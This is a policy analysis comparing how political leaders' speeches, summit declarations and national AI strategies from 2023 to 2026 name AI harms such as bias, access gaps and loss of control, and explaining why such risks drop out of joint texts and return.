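Harris meant that some AI systems make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. These mistakes can put the wrong person in prison. In an example with invented numbers, police compare a photograph of a thief with 100,000 faces on file, half of them white and half black. The software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 white faces and 1 in 1,000 black faces. This gives the police 5 innocent white suspects and 50 innocent black ones, although nobody intended to discriminate.

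Since January 2025, American leaders have mostly used the word "bias" to mean political slant. In his first week back in office, President Trump signed an executive order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". JD Vance repeated the demand in Paris a few weeks later. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk guidance that NIST, the American standards agency, publishes for companies. An order signed the same day, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

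The objection has some merit, because developers who correct for one kind of bias can introduce falsehoods, as Vance's example of a black George Washington showed, and a government can fairly refuse to buy a chatbot that gets history wrong. But political bias in an image generator is unrelated to a facial recognition system's error rate. Officials who treat "bias" as only a partisan word may stop checking who is wrongly arrested because of those errors. The Action Plan did not ask NIST to delete the word "bias", so the technical advice on unequal error rates could survive. The other two subjects on the plan's list, misinformation and climate, are also present harms that leaders named in 2023 and 2024.

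### The harms that leaders still name

The table traces six harms through speeches and joint texts, including some from earlier sections.

| Harm | Who named it, 2023–2024 | Who named it, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Harris; Bletchley signatories | Neither summit declaration; American leaders use "bias" for political slant |
| Surveillance | G7 labour ministers, about workplaces | Macron, about "mass control"; Vance, about hostile governments |
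| Harm to children | Sunak; Chile | Modi; Lula |
| Deceptive content | Harris; Bletchley signatories | Modi; Lula; Li Qiang |
| Environmental cost | Both Seoul texts | Both summit declarations; Modi in Paris |
| Concentrated power | Harris, in passing | Lula; Li Qiang; Modi; Vance, about large incumbents |

In New Delhi in February 2026, Narendra Modi said that deepfakes and fabricated content were "destabilizing open societies". He asked for watermarks and for labels on AI-generated content, like the nutrition labels on food. That passage is coded as "present harms, framed". He then called for an AI space that is "child-safe and family-guided", comparing it to a carefully chosen school syllabus, but only implied the harm, without saying what AI might do to children. The two passages total about 110 words in the address published by PMIndia.

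Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil's president, was blunter at the same summit. ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* (2026) reports that he said AI could fuel hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and femicide. He went further on disinformation, arguing that when manipulated with AI it distorts elections and puts democracy at risk, according to *Mission to India* (2026) on Planalto, the Brazilian presidency's news page. IANS's *Digital world returns to its homeland* (2026) reports that he also raised the risks to girls and women when he met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that day.

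The joint texts still covered AI's environmental impact, but Modi's speeches gave it less attention. In Paris he asked for AI models that need fewer resources and pointed out that the human brain runs on less power than most light bulbs. A year later, as host, he did not mention AI's energy use and invited companies to India, citing its "secure data centers".

Leaders seem to have kept talking about the harms they could blame on somebody else. Deepfakes come from criminals or political enemies, and the conglomerates Lula criticizes are foreign. Biased decisions often come from domestic institutions such as police forces, welfare offices and hospitals, which are among the main users of the software that makes them. A president who condemned a faulty algorithm might have to explain why the government had bought it. This is an inference from a handful of speeches, and American pressure over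 the word "bias" probably also played a part.

### Modi and Lula on being shut out

Modi spent more of his New Delhi address on access. He said AI "must be democratized", especially in the Global South, and summed up India's position in the acronym MANAV, the Hindi word for "human". Two of its five letters concern access. The N stands for national sovereignty, meaning that data belongs to those who generate it, and the second A stands for "accessible and inclusive", because AI should be "not a monopoly, but a multiplier".

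Modi criticized "some countries and companies" that treat AI as a strategic asset and develop it in secret. He proposed sharing code openly, which he thought would also make it safer because millions of young people could find its faults. Open code does help people find faults, but it also lets criminals remove a model's safeguards, a risk Modi did not discuss.

The N and the second A are in tension. Modi wanted other countries' code to be open and each country to own its data. The two demands are compatible if code and data are different kinds of property, and an Indian official could argue that they are, because a company writes its code on purpose while citizens produce data just by living. But a model's abilities come largely from its data, so shared models would probably be weaker if every country guarded its own.

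At the leaders' plenary, Modi asked for the Global South's priorities to be at the centre of AI governance. PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), an official summary, reports that he also cited the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up the world's resources to make them. He used it to argue that people must set AI's direction and build human values into it. The example illustrates loss of control briefly, but more clearly than the satellite navigation comparison in his opening address.

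Lula described access to AI as a matter of power. IANS quotes him saying, "Algorithms are not merely applications of mathematical codes". He called them part of a power structure and warned that without collective action, AI would deepen historical inequalities. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) reports his complaint about a present harm, that a few conglomerates appropriate the data of Brazil's citizens, companies and public bodies without returning equivalent value or income. On unequal access, he said that when a few control the algorithms and infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination".

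Dias, a Brazilian journalist, contrasts the speech with the rest of Lula's visit. Afterwards Lula told Pichai about his plan to attract data centres, and their meeting ended with a promise to deepen the partnership. Brazil had spent over $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. The speech can still be sincere, because a country that depends on a company has good reason to complain about its power and little choice but to keep buying. Lula reportedly hesitated to sign the summit's declaration, which leaves out the United Nations, but signed it. Meanwhile, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact of about a dozen countries on AI industry supply chains, and Brazil was not part of those talks.

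### China's offer

China has combined its case for wider access to AI with a proposal for a new institution. On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's speech in Washington on winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained about chip shortages and limits on the exchange of talent. He did not name the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (China Daily, 2025) reports that he also listed hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and the spread of AI as challenges, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

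The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later, on 16 July 2026. According to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), the signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, and the body is outside the UN system. Brazil is also a founding member. In February, Lula praised the Chinese plan but said that no such forum could replace the universality of the UN.

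In Shanghai the next day, Xi Jinping asked how the world could achieve "AI for all when the divide keeps widening", and said countries must help the Global South build capacity and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also wanted AI to be "always under human control", and opposed stretching the idea of national security to put one country's security before that of others. This last point repeats the complaint about chips in more polite terms.

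Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. He also promised to set up AI cooperation centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and to give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. If China divided the training places evenly among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, each would get only about seven a year.

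China has more AI computing power than any country except the United States, so it is an unusual representative for countries that lack access. Its complaint about chips is still real, and it benefits from linking that complaint to those of countries with no supercomputers. Coders should label both speeches "unequal access, framed" and note that the speaker also leads a country that wants to set the rules.

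### African leaders

Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, has raised unequal access several times. At a summit in Kigali on AI in Africa, he said that technological development was concentrated in a few countries and that Africa "cannot afford to be left behind, once again playing catch-up". His remedy was to "adapt, cooperate and compete". The passage fits both unequal access and falling behind, because he blames the concentration of technology in other countries but expects Africans to close the gap themselves. He put more emphasis on access in Geneva in July 2026, where, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), he said that AI must develop in a way that benefits people everywhere, including in Africa.

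Kenya's president, William Ruto, is harder to code. In May 2026 he and Emmanuel Macron chaired the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi. TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* (2026) reports that AI took centre stage there alongside energy, agriculture and finance for the first time. But Ruto's *Opening Statement During the Africa Forward Summit 2026* (2026) mentions AI only twice in 77 numbered paragraphs. He said of young Africans, "What they require is access", and went on to list education, digital infrastructure, capital, markets and opportunity. His strongest line, that Africa will not accept decisions "taken without its equal voice at the table", is about the UN Security Council, not AI.

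He did make that demand elsewhere, telling G7 leaders that Africa should take part in writing the rules for AI and other new technologies, according to Njaaga in *Engage Africa as a trade partner, not a hurdle*. The Nairobi summit's declaration is also more exact than his opening speech. In the passage quoted in People Daily's *African leaders adopt policy reducing reliance on global tech powers* (2026), the leaders say that taking part in the AI age requires investment in "the full digital and AI stack", which ranges from broadband to regional data centres and computing power.

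### Why nearly everyone can sign

Unequal access appears in all five summit texts. The UN General Assembly also took up the issue in July 2024, when it adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity.

One reason is that the remedy for unequal access is more AI. A government that fears losing control of AI wants companies to slow down or submit to tests, which costs them money, but a government that wants access is a potential customer. The United States can offer American models, China can offer Chinese ones, and both can say they are closing the divide. Governments can also sign without taking a position on whether superintelligence is near, and the word "access" is vague enough for each of them to read its own request into it.

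The requests become harder to grant as they get more specific. Skills training is the easiest to grant because it threatens nobody. Computing power costs much more. Modi said India's AI mission offered start-ups 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and would add 24,000 within six months. The total of 62,000 would be a serious public investment, but the American company xAI had put 100,000 into a single site in 2024. Governments also restrict who may buy the best chips, as Li complained.

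Data is a source of conflict between countries and the companies that want to train on it. A seat in rule-making is even harder to get, because it would limit what the leading countries may do. Access has much more support when it means supplying technology than when it means sharing authority over it. Lula went to New Delhi to ask for shared authority and got a supply of technology.

### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

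Critics of the Bletchley summit argued that talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. Others argue that a long list of social harms obscures the few dangers that could be fatal. Both arguments depend on attention being scarce, which is true of a summit agenda or an institute's staff, but less obviously true of public concern.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the first claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their analysis plan in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people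 more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence about ordinary readers, but it is weaker evidence about leaders. A participant can worry about every risk without giving anything up, whereas a minister who spends an afternoon on biological weapons cannot spend it on facial recognition. A few headlines are also much less exposure than two years of newspaper coverage.

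Erich Grunewald, who works on AI policy, looked at behaviour instead in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023). He examined new policies, internet searches, the social media followings of people who campaign on current harms, and the fundraising of organisations that work on them. He concluded that the increased attention to existential risk in 2023 had probably not reduced any of these. This evidence is closer to the question about governments, but he could not observe what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction. The campaigners' followings might have grown even faster.

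Measuring attention as a share of speakers makes crowding out look more common than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 leaders raise AI in one year, 20 of them mention bias, and 2 mention loss of control. Three years later, 130 raise AI, 40 mention bias, and 50 mention loss of control. The share mentioning bias has fallen from 50% to 31%, but the number has doubled. Far more leaders raised AI at the UN in 2026 than in 2023, so percentages alone could suggest that fewer leaders are mentioning a risk when the number has not fallen.

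The summit texts don't support either claim very well, since both bias and loss of control had dropped out of them by New Delhi. Leaders also raise the two kinds of risk together. Modi did so in New Delhi, and the Call for Control, whose signatories included Kenya and Kazakhstan, both warns about losing control and asks for wider access to expertise.

Concern about one risk could more plausibly crowd out work on another inside institutions, where staff and money are limited. Britain's safety institute set bias aside when ministers renamed it. But that change favoured national security, and ministers were talking more about growth than about extinction at the time.

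## How national AI strategies compare with the speeches

Officials who write national AI strategies usually name more risks than their leaders do in speeches. We would expect this, because the officials have more space and have to tell regulators, schools and police what to do next. The extra risks are mostly familiar ones, such as biased software, lost privacy and lost jobs. Few officials write at any length about losing control of AI.

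### Thirteen African strategies and 35 speeches

Iluobe and Selvan rated both speeches and national strategies from African governments, but did not compare the two country by country. Their first collection has 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, by leaders and ministers of ten states and by the African Union. Their second contains national strategies and policy frameworks. They count twelve countries in the second collection in their introduction but thirteen in their methods section, and they list thirteen plus the African Union in their results.

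Each strategy received four ratings. The first was for tone, which could be enthusiastic (AI as an opportunity), instrumental (AI as a development tool that needs managing) or cautious. The others were for how strongly the text presents AI as a driver of development, how prominent safety and risk are, and how much detail it gives on implementation, monitoring and enforcement. For the speeches, a "posture" replaced the last rating. Development Champions talk about growth and say little about risk, Governance Advocates stress ethics and regulation, and Strategic Balancers do some of both.

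The table combines their two sets of results but omits the ratings for development and detail. They rated development "high" everywhere except in Morocco's speeches ("medium"), and detail "substantive" for every strategy except Mauritania's ("moderate").

| Country | Strategy: tone | Strategy: safety | Speeches: tone | Speeches: safety | Speeches: posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Enthusiastic/instrumental | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
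| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Enthusiastic | Low | Development Champion |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Enthusiastic | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Morocco | Cautious | High | Cautious | High | Governance Advocate |
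| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Enthusiastic | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Enthusiastic/instrumental | Low | Development Champion |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Mixed | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – | – |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – | – |
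| Benin | Instrumental | Low | – | – | – |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | – | – | – |
| Uganda | – | – | Enthusiastic | Low | Development Champion |

Nine countries have ratings for both their national AI strategy and their speeches. The speeches rate lower on safety than the strategy in four of them (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Ghana and Rwanda), the same in four, and higher only in South Africa. The gap is widest in Ethiopia and Nigeria, at two steps on the scale. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium-high, while Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed and his colleagues spoke almost entirely about opportunity. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Zambia also have a more enthusiastic tone in their speeches than in their strategies, and no country has a more cautious one.

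This is weak evidence, because only five countries show any difference on safety. If a country's speeches were equally likely to rate above or below its strategy, the speeches would rate lower in at least four of the five about 19% of the time (6 of 32 possible outcomes). The result also depends on small judgements. In Ghana and Rwanda, the speeches rate only one step below the strategy, and if a second reader had rated those two countries' speeches one step higher, the speeches would rate lower in only two of the nine countries. Iluobe and Selvan do not report a second reader.

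The speeches are few, averaging about three for each government, and come only from occasions on which AI was a central subject. A president's passing remark about AI at a factory opening would not be included. Some material in other languages also had to be left out.

Some of the strategies are also less settled than others. South Africa, the one country that goes against the pattern, may have had only a framework or a draft to rate. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) excluded it because it had no formal strategy at the time. Morocco's strategy was still in progress at the end of 2025, according to a global list that two Canadian researchers compiled, although Iluobe and Selvan used documents that were public by mid-2026.

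The study's written conclusions follow its speech ratings more closely than its strategy ratings. It groups Ethiopia with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as countries focused on adoption, and places Nigeria in the middle. That matches the speeches, but Ethiopia's strategy rates above South Africa's on safety, and Nigeria's ties with Morocco's for the top rating. Seven of the thirteen strategies rate medium or higher, so the general finding that African governments neglect safety fits the speeches better than the strategies.

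A high rating also does not mean that officials warned about losing control of AI. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased software and surveillance, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power and systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Nearly all the safety language they found is about proximate risks. Kenya's strategy covers data colonialism, lost jobs and the power of platforms, and Nigeria's has a formal framework for assessing risks. Structural risks are largely missing from both the strategies and the speeches.

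The authors warn that strategies have an "abundance bias", meaning that officials write down more than their governments can carry out. The difference in the four countries may therefore have a less flattering explanation, since a consultant or a regional model can put a risk into a strategy without any minister having thought about it. The African Union's strategy rates medium-high and could have served as a model, but six national strategies rate low, so those governments did not simply copy its treatment of safety.

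### What 74 strategies have in common

The Canadian researchers' list comes from a much larger study, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). Faveri and Bhasin looked for strategies in 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had one by the end of 2025. They coded 74 of these, along with the regional strategies of the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They read every document once to build a list of goals, approaches and principles, then again to mark each item as present or absent, keeping the sentence that justified each mark.

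| Item in the strategy | Strategies that include it | Share of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI, as a principle | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights, as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security and law and order, as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Almost every government promises ethical AI, but fewer than 30 of the 74 strategies emphasise legislation or public consultation, and fewer than 35 include human dignity or diversity among their principles. Faveri and Bhasin think this gap risks "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without backing it with commitments.

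Azin and Zandhessami (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* by comparing governments' aims with the tools they chose. They found that innovation funding often matched economic goals, while regulation often failed to match ethical ones. They give their sample only as "15-20" strategies, which makes the finding hard to check, though the larger study supports it.

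The security figure looks surprisingly low compared with the speeches, because at least one leader has warned about misuse of AI every year since 2023. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments may leave the subject to separate defence and security strategies, as Canada did with its 2026 defence industrial strategy. If so, anyone who read only the AI strategies would underestimate how much governments worry about cyberattacks.

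The study cannot show how many strategies warn of losing control of AI, because its codebook has no item for that risk. The closest items cover "safe and responsible AI" and rules that address "safety and ethical risks", and a warning about a faulty medical scanner would fit both. Comparing the strategies with speeches from 2026 would also partly reflect the strategies' age. By the study's yearly counts, 51 of the 74 date from 2022 or earlier, before most officials had used ChatGPT, and 18 date from 2019.

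Marking a risk only as present or absent also treats one sentence and a whole chapter alike. A finer scale exists for American documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses scores from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that rated more than 1,000 laws, standards and other texts from one to three on each of 24 kinds of risk. A top score requires specific references and several sentences of description, so the scale comes close to distinguishing a frame from a mention.

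### Britain in 2021 and 2025

In the foreword to the UK's *National AI Strategy* (2021), two ministers, Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, named no harm AI might do. They wrote about growth, climate change and the need to keep up while "other countries also race". The main text does warn that systems trained on unrepresentative data could cement new forms of bias, that authoritarian governments could use AI for repression, and that people already faced "dual-use threats", meaning threats from technology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

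The officials also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most tasks. Ritchie and colleagues say the strategy covers catastrophic risk in a section at the end, but the introduction also raises it, before any of the policies. The officials wrote there that worry about systems not aligned with human aims was no longer confined to the fringes of the field. They said it was critical "to take seriously the possibility of AGI" and to steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction". They proposed modest remedies. Within six months they wanted teams to watch for developments in AI safety, and later they wanted work with defence officials and researchers on ways to "mitigate catastrophic risks".

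Under the codebook, this passage counts as "framed" for loss of control, though it includes almost nothing on the cause. It appeared two years before the Bletchley summit, when few leaders mentioned the risk, and the ministers did not mention the risk in their own page-and-a-half section.

Matt Clifford wrote the UK's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) as an independent adviser, and the government published it on the day Keir Starmer accepted its recommendations. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, opened his foreword by warning that Britain "risks falling behind" the United States and China. Clifford agreed, and judged that the risks from "underinvesting and underpreparing" were much greater than the risks from doing too much.

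Clifford called this an "asymmetric bet". He argued that if AI progress slows, the country will still benefit from today's systems and from better infrastructure and skills, and that if progress continues, it will need a stake in advanced AI to help decide what happens. The argument is sound for these two cases, but he leaves out a third, in which progress continues and the systems do serious harm. A larger investment could then make the loss bigger. He would probably answer that Britain needs to be at the frontier to have any say over safety, since he wrote that whoever builds these systems will choose their values and their approach to safety.

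Starmer took up that part of the case in his speech. Global Government Forum's *UK prime minister reveals plan for AI to ‘turbocharge every single element’* quotes him asking, "Whose values are going to shape this technology as it develops?" He also contrasted "AI maker" with "AI taker", and the plan uses the phrase "AI maker" too.

Starmer referred to AI's dangers in general terms, while the plan is more specific on two risks. Clifford wrote that "some jobs will be replaced by AI", that many would change and that an unknown number would appear, and he asked for more chances to retrain. He also wanted the AI Safety Institute to do more research on testing models and on society's resilience. He thought it essential "to act quickly" to explain how the government would regulate frontier models. Starmer promised to "test and understand" AI before regulating it, which is a slower timetable.

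But Clifford did not explain what the institute's tests were meant to catch. He expected AI agents to arrive "very soon" and discussed them as an economic change. He suggested that if existing regulators proved too timid, ministers could create a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and the power to license trials that override sector rules. Clifford had helped organise the Bletchley summit, and in 2025 he supported the institute's safety work, but he did not repeat the warning about AGI that officials had given in 2021, when the technology was far weaker.

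### The American plan and the speeches around it

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the day of President Trump's speech about winning the AI race. White House officials shared his view of the main danger. Kraus quotes them as saying that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and complaining that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct.

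The same officials also listed several dangers that JD Vance had left out of his Paris speech five months earlier. They wrote that frontier models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and they wanted the government to test models for these abilities. They also asked for checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, which a terrorist could use to build a virus. The G7 had asked developers to test for biological threats too, in its Hiroshima code of conduct, so on this subject the officials proposed something similar to the kind of code they attack in the plan.

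On jobs, America's AI Action Plan repeats the administration's promise that AI will complement workers, not replace them. But it also directs the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on employment and help pay for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI. The retraining proposal assumes that AI will displace some workers, which Vance had denied in Paris.

One recommendation comes close to loss of control. The officials acknowledged that even the developers of frontier models often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. They proposed a research programme, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding models, controlling them and making them harder to attack. They said soldiers could not rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. The best label is loss of control, "implied", because they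 did not describe a system that resists people. Fourteen months later Trump called the threat from AI a hoax, although his own administration's plan had called for research on controlling AI.

Trump did raise the biological danger in a speech at the UN two months after the plan came out. Of the risks on the officials' list, he chose the one where someone is clearly to blame.

### China and India

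Chinese leaders' language about risk stays close to the written plans. The State Council, China's cabinet, warned in its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan that AI could change the structure of employment, violate privacy and disturb international relations, and said AI development should be safe, reliable and controllable. Xi Jinping used the same three adjectives when he addressed the Politburo in April 2025, nearly eight years later, so the concern about control was not new.

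The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are mainly about spreading AI through the economy. They also list black-box models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination as risks, and they tell officials to assess the threat to employment and steer investment towards work that creates jobs. Premier Li Qiang's list of challenges in Shanghai a month earlier, as China Daily reported it, included hallucinations but not discrimination or jobs. The lists seem to differ because the guidelines were addressed to provincial officials, who have to deal with laid-off workers, while Li was speaking to foreign delegates.

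India is the clearest case of a government's summit text leaving out a risk that its officials wrote down elsewhere. In the country's first AI strategy, published in 2018, the government's policy institute NITI Aayog concentrated on farming, health, education, cities and transport, but also discussed biased data, privacy and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. In November 2025 the IT ministry published AI governance guidelines that list six kinds of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risk, loss of control, and threats to national security.

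Loss of control gets only one line in that list, with disruption to public order as the feared result, and the main remedies, such as a national database of AI incidents, apply to all six risks. The ministry also put "innovation over restraint" among its seven principles. Even so, the guidelines mention loss of control, while the declaration from the New Delhi summit three months later does not contain the word "risk". Narendra Modi's remarks on deepfakes and the paper clip machine came closer to his officials' list than the declaration did, but he did not use the phrase "loss of control".

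## Why a risk leaves leaders' speeches or returns to them

Officials in Britain and India had described the risk of losing control of AI in writing, so a lack of advice does not explain why some leaders left it out of their speeches.

Loss of control is also the best risk for testing explanations, because a good explanation has to fit both when the risk disappeared from joint texts and when it returned. The Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024 included it, the Paris text of February 2025 did not, and the Call for Control of September 2026 included it again.

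### Downs's cycle

Attention to a risk may fall without anyone trying to reduce it. In a 1972 article on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a problem tends to pass through five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle.

| Stage | What happens | Possible match for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Experts worry, but the public does not | Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
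| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | The public notices and expects a solution | 2023, up to Bletchley |
| Realising the cost | People learn what a solution would take and who would lose by it | Late 2023 and 2024 |
| Gradual decline | Interest fades and another issue takes over | 2025 |
| Post-problem | Long neglect, with occasional returns | 2026, perhaps |

In the fourth stage of Downs's cycle, as Simonpoli (2023) summarises it, some people lose heart, others see that change would threaten their own position, and the rest get bored. Downs thought the cycle most likely for problems that hurt only a minority, that come from arrangements benefiting many or powerful people, and that don't stay exciting. Loss of control easily met the first two conditions in 2024, when it had hurt almost nobody and the race to build better models was making a lot of people rich. It is more exciting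 than most policy problems, but that may have made it easier for opponents to dismiss as a film plot.

Downs also expected the institutions that governments create during the alarm to outlive it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked his idea against the records of American government bodies and found that organisational activity peaks at the same time as public concern or just after it. The safety institutes fit this pattern, since Britain and the United States launched theirs around the time of Bletchley and the international network followed in autumn 2024.

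Downs's cycle fits the disappearance of loss of control from leaders' speeches well. It allows for a return too, but Downs gave no rule for when one should come, so a return at almost any date would fit. The return was larger than the first wave. At most two leaders described loss of control at any length at the UN in 2023, whereas 20 governments signed a warning about it in 2026. Something besides boredom and its passing must have contributed. Downs was also writing about the American public, and leaders' attention may not follow the same pattern.

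### A new government in Washington

Many people's first explanation for the silence is Donald Trump. The argument has two premises:

1. Other governments adjust what they say about AI to suit Washington, which leads the technology and can punish rules it dislikes.
2. From 20 January 2025, Washington wanted less talk of AI risk.

Kraus calls the change of US administration a major factor. Kraus notes that President Biden's officials sponsored the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI and helped set up the network of safety institutes. Trump's officials lobbied against the EU's AI Act, and in February 2025 Trump signed an order that planned tariffs and other measures against foreign digital taxes and similar policies. Kraus reasons that leaders who wanted to ease tensions with him would hesitate to push AI policies he disliked.

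The timing weakens this account of the Paris summit. Trump had been in office for only 16 days when the EU's vote on the text opened, and the French had been preparing their themes since the summer of 2024, before his election. France had also changed its mind about regulation much earlier. In 2022 it proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. About 18 months later, around the time of the Bletchley summit, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In a joint paper, the three countries called for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". Kraus himself uses this reversal to show that Trump cannot be the whole explanation.

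Trump may still have mattered in Paris. The Biden administration would probably have asked for some safety language, whereas Trump's opposed it, if the *Times* report of American demands was right.

Trump's presidency cannot explain the risk's return, because he was still in office in September 2026 and had called the threat a hoax only days before the Call appeared. The leaders of Canada, Germany and Australia signed it anyway, despite having a great deal of trade to lose. American influence was still visible in the list of signatories, but it no longer kept the subject out of joint texts.

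### The host's theme

A second argument concerns the host, who controls the theme and oversees the draft. Hosts often want a summit to bring in investment, and warnings about losing control of AI don't attract investors.

The Paris summit in February 2025 fits this closely. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, call it "a successful fundraiser" and recall banners in the main hall that promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The programme had no slot for the companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also writing for RUSI, reports that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

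If the host's interests determined which risks a summit text mentions, the same host should produce similar texts each time. Macron provided a test of this on 9 November 2026, when he brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), he had written that AI's rapid progress brought "real risks" to collective security.

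The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reads like a reply to the February 2025 text. The signatories agree to build a common framework for testing frontier models. They want it to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers promise ways to shut down their models, even during training, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration's codebook label is "loss of control, framed".

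The Dutch government lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc lists six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The shorter list of countries may be earlier. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part, but the United States did not sign.

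Macron was still interested in investment. On 2 December, 23 days after his meeting about AI's dangers, he held another about competitiveness. The Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), issued that day, urged European "leadership and competitiveness" and coincided with the launch of a public-private research initiative on "sovereign" AI. A host's interests can explain why a risk is missing from a given meeting, but not why Macron, whose interests had not changed, called a meeting about that risk 21 months later.

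Whatever changed Macron's emphasis in 2026 probably happened between June and November. When France hosted the G7 at Evian in June, leaders left frontier models to finance officials. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not refer to the Hiroshima process, although ministers had updated its reporting framework in May.

### How many governments must agree

Anda Bologa's point for CEPA about the breadth of the New Delhi declaration can be extended to joint texts in general. Everyone who signs must consent to the text, so each additional government is one more that may object to mentioning a particular risk. A text meant for nearly every government will therefore contain only what none of them objects to.

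| Joint text | Countries | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Framed |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 | Absent |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | Framed |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 at first count | Absent |
| G7 at Kananaskis, June 2025 | 7 | Absent |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 by 24 February | Absent |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 at launch | Framed |
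| Paris, November 2026 | 9 | Framed |

The counts exclude the EU and other organisations. Both texts with more than 50 countries omit loss of control. Of the six with fewer than 30, four describe it and two, from Seoul and Kananaskis, don't. Ministers filled in the detail a day after the Seoul leaders' text, but not after the text from the seven leaders at Kananaskis. A large membership may be enough to keep the risk out, though only two cases support this. A small membership clearly isn't enough to bring it in.

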